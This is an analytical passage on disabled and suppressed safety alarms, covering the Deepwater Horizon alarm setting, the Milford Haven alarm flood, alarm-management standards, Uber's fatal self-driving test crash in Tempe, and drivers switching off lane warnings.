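On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion and fire killed 11 people, and the rig sank two days later. Transocean owned the rig and operated it under contract to BP.

In July 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been "inhibited". WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that he said the system still monitored the rig for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas, but with its sound and light alarms off. According to Claims Journal (2010), he said rig managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

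PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports Williams's testimony that the alarm had been disabled for a year. He had told his supervisors about the setting, and they replied that they had orders to keep it, according to an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On the night of the explosion, workers had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers, Fox News reports.

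Transocean responded with statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. It also released part of an April inspection report, which found no faulty or inhibited gas detectors. This evidence may be consistent with Williams's account, because a gas detector can work normally, and even set off an alarm nearby or on the bridge, while the general alarm stays silent. The accounts conflict only if Williams meant that the detectors themselves were inhibited at the time of the inspection.

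The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) blurs this distinction. In a passage quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, it describes "certain gas detectors" as inhibited but says they would still report gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm. It attributes both this account and the claim that the setting was standard practice to the chief electronics technician.

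gCaptain, a maritime news site, defends the setting. Smoke from a welding shop or steam from a shower can set off a detector, and the bridge crew would still see the alarm on their panel. The National Academies also describe a system that let the bridge crew monitor fire and gas detection. On this view, the setting did not remove the warning but gave someone a chance to check it before waking everyone.

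That arrangement depends on the person on the bridge noticing the alarm, judging it correctly and sounding the general alarm quickly. It is sensible for smoke in a welding shop, but much riskier for a gas cloud that might ignite at any moment. The Coast Guard also found that the crew had not followed the rig's own emergency notification procedures.

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told*, Vice-Admiral Brian Salerno of the Coast Guard told a congressional committee that bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems may have made the disaster worse. Investigators did not blame the silenced alarms for the blowout itself. Williams testified that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. It is unknown how many of the 11 people killed would have survived if a general alarm had sounded.

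### Waking the crew only when detectors agree

A rig could set its general alarm to sound automatically when two detectors indicate gas at the same time. This would avoid waking the crew for every signal without relying on one person to pass the warning on.

Suppose a rig has 20 detectors, and each one gives a false signal about once a month that lasts 1 minute. If any single detector can set off the general alarm, the crew will wake to about 20 false alarms a month. If two signals must overlap, the expected number of false alarms is:

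number of pairs × 2 × duration ÷ minutes in a month = 190 × 2 × 1 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.009 a month

That is about one false alarm every nine and a half years. The factor of 2 is there because the second signal can begin up to a minute before or after the first.

The calculation assumes that detectors fail independently, but an electrical fault or smoke spreading through a workshop could trigger several at once. Requiring two detectors also delays the alarm until gas has reached both. A small leak might reach only one, so the bridge crew would still need to respond to single signals.

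### Too many true alarms at once

True alarms can also overwhelm a control room. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, and most or all of them may be true. One failed pump can cause low flow, low pressure and high temperature in several parts of a plant, each with its own alarm. Better sensors won't prevent this, because the readings are already accurate.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 10 seconds to read and understand, the two operators could have handled only 132 between them, with no time left to act on any.

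HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the operators' screens gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but wouldn't have corrected the valve reading.

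In its lessons from the explosion, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends limiting alarms to a number that an operator can monitor effectively, but also having a critical high-level alarm on the vessel that collects liquid from waste gas before the gas is burned. This alarm would prompt operators to drain the vessel before it overflows.

### What alarm-management standards require

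Three documents set out good practice for industrial alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. ISA-18.2 is an American standard published in 2009 and revised in 2016. IEC 62682 is an international standard based largely on ISA-18.2, and its second edition appeared in 2022.

All three treat an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from an operator. Before adding an alarm, engineers should record what the operator must do and what will happen if nobody responds. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal shouldn't be an alarm, though it may belong in a log or a maintenance list.

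They also give targets for how often alarms should occur. In EEMUA 191, a rate below one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator in normal conditions, and up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset should be manageable. ISA-18.2 suggests about 6 alarms an hour, with about 12 as the most an operator can manage. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in 10 minutes.

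By these targets, Metro's average alarm rate was high but not extreme. Three consoles shared the track-circuit alarms, so each received about 16 an hour if the load was even. The flickering circuits probably produced bursts well above that average. The more basic failure was that thousands of alarms had no defined response. An engineer applying the rule that every alarm needs one would have had to decide what a controller should do when a circuit stopped detecting a train, and would have had good reason to separate those alarms from the ones for phantom trains.

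The standards allow operators to silence alarms under controlled conditions. An operator can "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, and it then returns automatically. Taking an alarm out of service for longer requires authorisation and a record of the decision. On the Deepwater Horizon, such a record might have shown which alarms the setting affected and who had approved it. Authorisation alone gives limited protection, as at Guam, where the FAA had approved inhibiting the altitude warning. Someone also has to review the decision and make sure that another safeguard covers the danger in the meantime.

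### Whether the standards improve response

The case for these practices is based more on accidents and engineering judgement than on measurements of how operators respond. Milford Haven makes it plausible that operators need protection from alarm floods, but a single accident can't establish whether 10 alarms in 10 minutes is the right limit. The right limit surely depends on how much work each alarm creates, since ten alarms that each need a glance are easier to handle than three that each need a phone call and a change to the plant.

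Nurses' responses improved modestly in the intensive care units that introduced an alarm manual, but that result may not carry over to control rooms.

After Fort Totten, WMATA began work on real-time alerts for lost trains, starting with a better algorithm to reduce false alarms. The NTSB expected this to help controllers respond more effectively, but it published its report too early to measure the result.

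As in hospitals, a lower alarm count doesn't prove that people respond better. Metro's software kept the alarm list short by deleting any alarm that controllers left unanswered for a minute. A company that judged its control room by the number of alarms on the screen might have considered this a success. A better test would be to simulate faults during training, before and after a change to the alarm system, and measure how many of the faults operators find and how quickly they deal with them.

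## The Uber test car and its disabled emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver on board whose job was to watch the road and take over when the automation failed.

The unwanted alarms in control rooms were sounds and messages, but in a car that brakes for itself, a false alarm can cause hard braking at 45 mph for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Because of this risk, Uber had programmed its software to hold back hard braking for one second. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted Volvo emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, though not in response to false alarms. The safety driver made neither decision.

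### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where it would go. The software based this prediction on the object's past positions and on a goal assigned to its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary.

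This design was badly suited to someone crossing mid-block. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
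|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Not yet detected | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and other | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle moving along the next lane | None |
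| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | | Bicycle | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Driver turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

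The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had already slowed the car slightly for a planned right turn.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. When it kept a classification long enough to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist would. As a result, it did not register an emergency until it had more than four seconds of data about a person walking into the car's path.

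### The one-second delay

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The second limit governs how abruptly the brakes come on.

The software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second but got no alert that it had begun. If the danger remained and braking could still prevent the collision, the software would brake up to its limits. If braking could not prevent the collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

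According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber used the delay because it was concerned that the software would detect hazards that did not exist and put the car through "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the software had wrongly detected an emergency on 1 trip in 100, the cars would have braked hard for nothing 500 times, with other traffic behind them. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times. Needless braking may not have caused those crashes, since cars with human drivers also get hit from behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking could make technical sense in an unfinished system, but objected to combining it with not braking when a crash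 was unavoidable.

Some arithmetic shows how much each restriction mattered. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact, judging by its recorded speeds. The constant deceleration needed to stop in that distance is:

speed² / (2 × distance) = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

This deceleration exceeds the software's limit of 7 m/s² but not the 9 m/s² (0.92 g) that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. The table gives rough impact speeds for different designs, assuming the brakes respond instantly.

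| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Uber's actual design | 39 mph |
| Brake at once within Uber's limits, even if a crash is unavoidable | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, but apply the brakes four times as abruptly | 22 mph |
| Brake at once as hard as the road allows | Car stops just short |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. The software would still have calculated that it couldn't prevent the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun slowing gradually one second earlier. The limit on how abruptly the car could brake also meant that it would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

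Uber could have reduced false alarms while reducing safety less. A needless sound does much less harm than needless hard braking, so the threshold for alerting the driver could have been lower than the threshold for braking. The car could also have braked moderately during the one-second check. A deceleration of 3 metres per second squared would have taken nearly 7 mph off its speed in that second, and would have been a fairly minor nuisance if the hazard had turned out to be false.

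### What the preliminary report said

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, gave a somewhat different account, and much of the early news coverage relied on it.

| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| First classification | Unknown object | Vehicle |
| Software registers an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
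| Deceleration that counts as emergency braking | Over 6.5 m/s² | Over 7 m/s² |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Not enabled when the car drove itself | Delayed for 1 second, then allowed within limits if it would prevent a collision |
| Alert to the driver | System not designed to give one | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Driver's personal phone | Not in use, according to her | Streaming a television show |

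The most important difference between the preliminary and final reports concerns emergency braking. The preliminary report gives the impression that Uber had turned its own emergency braking off. According to the final report, the software could still brake quite hard after the delay, up to 7 metres per second squared. The two descriptions are closer than they look, because the preliminary report defined emergency braking as anything above a similar limit.

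The reasons given are also similar. In May 2018, Uber said it had not enabled emergency braking, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Braking hard for no reason is erratic, so this is probably the same concern about false alarms.

### Why Volvo's system was off

The Volvo XC90 came with a system called City Safety, which warns the driver of an impending collision and then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It worked normally when a person was driving. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to make the system turn off automatically when Uber's software took control.

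Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also could not prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands. Streetsblog USA reports a similar explanation from Uber officials, who said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

The recorded reason for disabling Volvo's functions was interference between two systems, not a history of needless braking, though misread radar signals might have produced false alarms. This was easy to miss in the preliminary report, which said that the functions were disabled and later gave "erratic vehicle behavior" as Uber's reason for not enabling emergency braking. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, put the two statements side by side, which could lead readers to apply Uber's reason to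 Volvo's system.

Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. Volvo's warnings and automatic braking then stayed on while the car drove itself. As with the altitude warnings at Guam, there was a less drastic solution than switching the protection off, but Uber adopted it only after a death.

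### How Volvo's system might have performed

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, changing how fast and at what angle Herzberg walked. In the simulation, City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing enough for her to walk clear, though it didn't necessarily stop. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

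The system's manufacturer produced these results, assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also traveling at close to 43 mph, the system's stated speed limit for pedestrians, when the braking would have begun. City Safety might have done worse in real conditions at night.

Independent tests support the general conclusion, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard XC90 at the crash speed towards a dummy crossing with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, and that Uber had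 removed it without fully replacing what it could do.

### Other explanations for the software's behaviour

Several reports suggest that Uber also wanted a smoother ride. Business Insider spoke with seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and saw internal emails and meeting notes. The employees alleged that senior managers were preoccupied with giving Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride, due around April 2018. According to Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, this preoccupation partly motivated the decision to turn off emergency braking.

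A wish for comfort is compatible with Uber's concern about false alarms, since needless braking is also uncomfortable. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, by the technology writer Brad Templeton, describes pressure to limit embarrassing incidents during a demonstration, such as "braking for a ghost". Still, the motive affects whether the delay was justified. A company has a safety reason to reduce needless braking if it risks a rear-end crash, but if it would only leave a passenger unimpressed, the company should accept far more of it to avoid missing a real hazard. The allegations come from unnamed insiders, and the NTSB records only Uber's stated reason.

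An article archived by the AI Incident Database makes the same point about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. It argues that a jerky ride in Cruise's cars could be a sign of proper caution, because a jerky ride is much better than a smooth one that sometimes kills a pedestrian.

Another early explanation was that Uber, in trying to avoid false alarms, had set the detection software's threshold for reacting to objects too high. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, summarised a report by the news site The Information that the car had detected Herzberg but decided it "didn't need to react right away". A longer extract in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* attributes this to settings that made the car react less to harmless objects, such as a floating plastic bag.

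Templeton disputes this in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*. He points out that, in the NTSB's account, the software misclassified Herzberg as something harmless, such as a vehicle in another lane, and never dismissed her as a false alarm. The timeline supports him. Software can treat a real person as no threat because someone tuned it to ignore doubtful objects or because it predicted her path wrongly. A different threshold would help only in the first case. The evidence for tuning is an anonymous leak, while the faulty predictions are recorded in the car's data.

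### A driver who relied on silence

Uber's design made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency. The company's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and not use her phone. Records from the phone's streaming service show that her account was playing a television show for all 39 minutes the car was on public roads.

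A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

She told investigators that she had been attending to a tablet that showed the car's route and let her record problems. The tablet's data contradict this, because it showed nothing that required a response and she entered nothing on it after about the first minute of the final 19 minutes.

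An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB found that streetlights lit the road well enough and that nothing blocked the driver's view. It calculated that she could have stopped in time by braking fully about 2 seconds before impact. That estimate seems too strict. Braking from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 2.1 seconds, but the car travels only about 70 feet while stopping. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 1.1 seconds, so she could have begun full braking as late as that before impact.

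The alert came too late for almost anyone to act on, so this wasn't a cry-wolf effect. Some evidence suggests that the operator did comply with alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, while the show was playing, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. One response is weak evidence, especially without knowing where she was looking at the time.

If the operator typically took 3 seconds to react, even Volvo's warning would have come too late for her to brake, so Volvo's automatic braking would have mattered more. An alert at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have given her enough time, but alerts for every newly detected object would have sounded constantly.

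The operator relied too much on the system. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, so she had good reason to think that it was usually safe when the system gave no alert. The NTSB calls such overreliance "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

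Suppressing false alarms can make this problem worse. When a car brakes for nothing, the driver sees that its software makes mistakes. Uber's delay hid some of those mistakes, because the driver received no signal when the software classified a situation as an emergency and then reversed that assessment. The car would therefore have seemed more dependable to the driver than it was. No experiment tested this on Uber's drivers, but it follows from what the NTSB says about systems that rarely fail. The delay may have made drivers less attentive while leaving them responsible for responding to emergencies.

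### When safety drivers switch off the automation

Safety drivers could disengage the software at any time by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing a red knob. The Tempe investigation does not describe any driver who did this to avoid needless braking. Turning on the self-driving mode automatically disabled Volvo's emergency braking system, and the one-second delay was part of Uber's code, so the driver chose neither.

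Uber's test records might contain examples of the car braking for nothing. When a driver took over, the tablet displayed two icons for 10 seconds. The driver was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially dangerous and "Autonomy" if it had been harmless. In harmless situations, drivers usually took over because the car had behaved oddly, so a driver who took over after the car braked for nothing would probably have pressed "Autonomy".

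Uber paid its drivers to take over when the car drove badly, so a single takeover doesn't show disuse. Better evidence would be a driver who stayed in manual mode afterwards, or who regularly took control just before places where the car tended to brake unnecessarily. Private owners are freer to leave such features off, since nobody employs them to test the car.

California requires companies to report each year how often their software disengages during tests. These counts are a poor measure of disuse or of safety. The NTSB cites a criticism by Koopman and Osyk that a company could reduce its count by raising the threshold at which the system hands over control, which would leave the software driving in situations it can't handle. A more cautious company might report more disengagements. A lower count, like a lower number of alarms on a control-room screen, can mean that the system has improved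 or that it no longer alerts the operator when it should.

### From two people to one

When the driver began her training, every test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person.

Uber said that the new tablet had made recording events simple enough for the driver to do, and that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. Cruise used two people per car (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that Uber's change to one person gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard. A second person would also have made it harder for the driver to watch a television show unnoticed, which may have mattered more in this case.

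Uber could have used the camera inside the car to replace some of that supervision, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Because the checks were so infrequent, the true number was probably higher. Uber had evidence before the crash that some drivers weren't watching the road, but it still relied on them as the main protection in an emergency.

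### Whether the NTSB said enough about the software

The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which resulted from a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, which may have been due to the methamphetamine in her blood.

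This statement of cause does not name the software's errors, and arguably understates them. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the driver was looking down, but failed to use that information. Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained drivers for such encounters, and drivers told investigators that they had them routinely.

Uber's later simulation strengthens the objection. With software from September 2018, the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she was crossing, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. The new version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. These changes would have saved far more time than removing the one-second delay.

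The NTSB's findings cover the software's limitations in detail, but the agency reasoned that a system under development will make errors, so the safety of a test on public roads depends on other protections. This reasoning supports putting more weight on the missing safeguards than on any particular error in the code. It gives less support for naming the driver first, because the NTSB also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a test programme that depends on one person's sustained attention has a predictable weakness that only the company can correct.

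The driver had started a television show before the car reached public roads and left it playing, which broke a rule she had been taught. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency, which call for different remedies. Enforcement can deter phone use, but it does little to help a driver who is looking at the road and has stopped noticing what is there.

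The NTSB doesn't decide legal blame. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and an Arizona court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Supervision after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours.

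Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and let the brakes come on four times as abruptly. It told the NTSB that these changes had not led to more false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. A car needs less than a third of the distance to stop from 25 mph as from 45 mph, so it should face far fewer situations that call for hard braking at the lower speed. Uber had also improved its detection software at the same time.

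A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. With a 3-second limit on the night of the crash, the chime would have sounded about seven times in the last three minutes. The final chime would have come about 3 seconds before impact, leaving the driver nearly 2 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake fully.

The chime is itself an alarm and can become a nuisance, for example if it sounds while a driver is looking to one side to check a junction. Uber's system had an advantage over most alarms in hospitals and control rooms because a supervisor reviewed the video after each chime. A driver who ignored the chime would have to explain why, and a supervisor who saw many needless chimes could ask for a different setting.

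Government rules on supervising test drivers were still loose when the NTSB published its final report. Arizona had no specific safety requirements for test cars with a person inside. Federal guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring drivers' attention was "reasonable and appropriate". Companies could voluntarily report their safety measures to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these reports and check that each company was adequately monitoring its drivers' attention.

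## Drivers who switch off warnings in ordinary cars

Before the Tempe crash, Uber decided which protections stayed on while the car drove itself, but owners of ordinary cars can often switch protections off themselves with a button or a setting. Researchers have measured how often owners do this by checking the settings of cars brought in for servicing. In 2016, more than nine in ten owners had left their collision systems on, but about half had switched off the system that responds when the car drifts out of its lane.

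False alarms might explain why some owners switch off a warning, but an owner may also switch off one that is nearly always correct. A simulator experiment by Lees and Lee suggests why the two cases differ.

### False alarms and unnecessary alarms in a simulator

Lees and Lee had 64 people aged 20 to 35 drive a simulated car for about 27 minutes on a road with a 35 mph limit. Every driver encountered the same 17 events. Twelve needed no response, such as a car ahead slowing gently to turn right. Four were more serious versions of those events, in which drivers had to brake or steer to avoid a collision. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

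Three groups of 16 drivers had a collision warning that began sounding 2 seconds before an event, and a fourth group had no warning. Half of each group also searched for phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

| | Accurate system | Unnecessary alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of dangerous events | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warnings of harmless events | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Warnings with no visible cause | 0 | 0 | 12 |
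| Share of warnings that were true | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Drivers' trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Both faulty systems had the same positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct), yet drivers trusted the one that gave unnecessary alarms about as much as the accurate one. They braked after 82% of unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 7.5 mph, compared with 35% and 0.5 mph for false alarms. Some of this difference comes from the events themselves, because drivers braked for harmless events even without a warning. But the group with unnecessary alarms braked at those events more often than any other group.

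The effect carried over to true warnings. In the four serious events, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than everyone else, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed less and swerved more, much like drivers with no system.

Habituation can't explain this result, because both groups heard 17 alarms with the same sound. Lees and Lee's explanation is that drivers who can see what set off an alarm learn how the system works, even if the alarm wasn't needed, and that drivers learn nothing from an alarm with no visible cause.

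A simpler explanation is that the unnecessary alarms were still informative. Each one came just before an event on the road ahead, and drivers evidently thought most of those events worth braking for. In the other group, only 5 of the 17 alarms came just before an event. If drivers judged the system by whether its alarms pointed to something real, one system was right every time and the other 29% of the time. This might also help explain why student pilots did so well with the lower-threshold traffic alert in Wickens and Colcombe's simulator, where even a false warning concerned another aircraft on the map.

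Distracted drivers with any of the three systems, even the one with false alarms, took their foot off the accelerator sooner in the serious events than distracted drivers with no system. Undistracted drivers with the accurate system were slower to do this than undistracted drivers with no system, perhaps because they had learned to wait for the alarm.

The experiment has important limits. Collisions were rare and about equally common in every group, and the type of system made no detectable difference when the parked car pulled out. Drivers also heard alarms far more often than they would on the road. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which a collision warning sounded about once every 100 miles. At that rate, drivers would hear 17 warnings in about 1,700 miles, compared with about 16 miles in the simulator. Lees and Lee acknowledge that drivers might grow annoyed by unnecessary alarms after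 longer exposure. Researchers have been able to examine this with lane warnings.

### How many owners leave the systems on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, sends observers to dealers' service departments to record the settings of customers' cars. In an early study of Hondas, only a third had the lane warning on, while all but one had the collision warning on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) later covered 983 cars from nine makers, examined in 2016. All had some kind of lane system, and some had other systems too.

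| System | Share switched on, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Blind-spot monitoring | 99% |
| Warning of traffic crossing behind the car | 97% |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | 93% |
| Driver-attention alert | 90% |
| Lane warning or lane steering | 51% |

Owners were therefore not switching off warnings in general. Something about lane systems put them off.

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated these observations in the Washington, DC, area between August and October 2023. They recorded lane settings in 2,384 cars from six makers and found the lane systems switched on in 87%. Nearly all of these cars could also steer or brake lightly to return to the lane, compared with only 44% of the 2016 cars.

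| Maker | Cars | Lane warning or steering on | How the car warns of leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Driver chooses vibration or sound |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound |

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes from this that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying lane alerts. That seems too generous, because the observers spent longer at Mazda and Volvo dealers, and those two makers supplied 60% of the cars. Among the other four makers' cars, 73% had the system switched on. But use rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, which took part in both studies, so the makeup of the sample doesn't explain the whole improvement.

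The 87% figure also counts any car with either function on. Ford, Mazda and some Volvo models let the owner keep the steering assistance on and turn off the warning, so part of the rise may come from people who still dislike the warnings but accept the steering assistance. But among the Fords, more were set to give warnings only (42%) than had the steering assistance on (35%).

None of these figures measures compliance, because an owner who leaves a warning on but ignores it counts as a user. The sample leaves out cars whose owners don't go to dealers for servicing, and people around Washington have more education and higher incomes than the average American.

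### Why lane warnings go off more, and get switched off more

A lane warning sounds when the car crosses a lane marking without a turn signal. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, so even an attentive driver can set it off several times on one trip. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) quotes Ian Reagan, lead author of the 2016 study, as saying that lane alerts can sound fairly often in normal driving without imminent danger. A collision warning sounds only when the car is closing in on something ahead, which happens much less often.

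Most of these warnings are correct, because the car is leaving its lane without a signal, but they are nuisance alarms to a driver who meant to change lanes. In the 2016 study, owners who switched off their lane systems were more likely than other owners to consider the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Those complaints suggest annoyance at correct warnings, although an owner might also call a false alarm unnecessary.

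Lane systems were also easier to switch off. Most of those in the 2016 study had an off button, while collision systems usually didn't. In the Volvo XC90, owners had to go through several menu steps to switch off the lane system, and 86% of these systems were on. Some of the gap between lane and collision systems may therefore reflect the controls rather than the warnings.

Owners who switch off lane warnings may also be judging, sensibly, that they lose little. Cox and colleagues cite estimates that collision warnings with automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane warnings cut the crashes they address by only 3% to 11%. But those estimates compare cars with and without the equipment, whether or not it was switched on, so low use can make a warning look less effective than it is. If only half of the owners had the warning on, and they were otherwise like the rest,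 an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean about 22% among the cars with the warning on.

Some lane-drift crashes probably can't be prevented by any warning. IIHS cites another of its studies, which found that the driver was incapacitated, for instance asleep or ill, in about a third of such crashes. A warning might wake a sleeping driver but would not help one who had lost consciousness. Automatic steering could still help, but only if the driver recovered in time to take over.

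### Annoyance and distrust

Owners may switch a warning system off because correct warnings annoy them or because false ones make them distrust it. A gentler signal may be enough for an annoyed owner, but an owner who distrusts the warnings needs a system that makes fewer mistakes.

Replacing sound with vibration doesn't change the number of warnings or the share that are true, so it helps to separate distrust of the warnings from dislike of the signal. In 2016, 54% of lane warning systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on, compared with 46% of those that made a sound. Cox and colleagues also describe a large field study from 2016 in which drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by 9 to 1. Distrust can't explain that preference, because both signals gave the same warning. The lane warning in that car was on twice as often as in a car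 that could only beep.

Comparing cars gives less clear evidence than the drivers' own choices. In 2023, the two makers that relied on sound had the lowest use, but the data for each came from a single dealership, and the Kia figure is based on 41 cars. Mazda, which gave its owners a choice, had the highest use.

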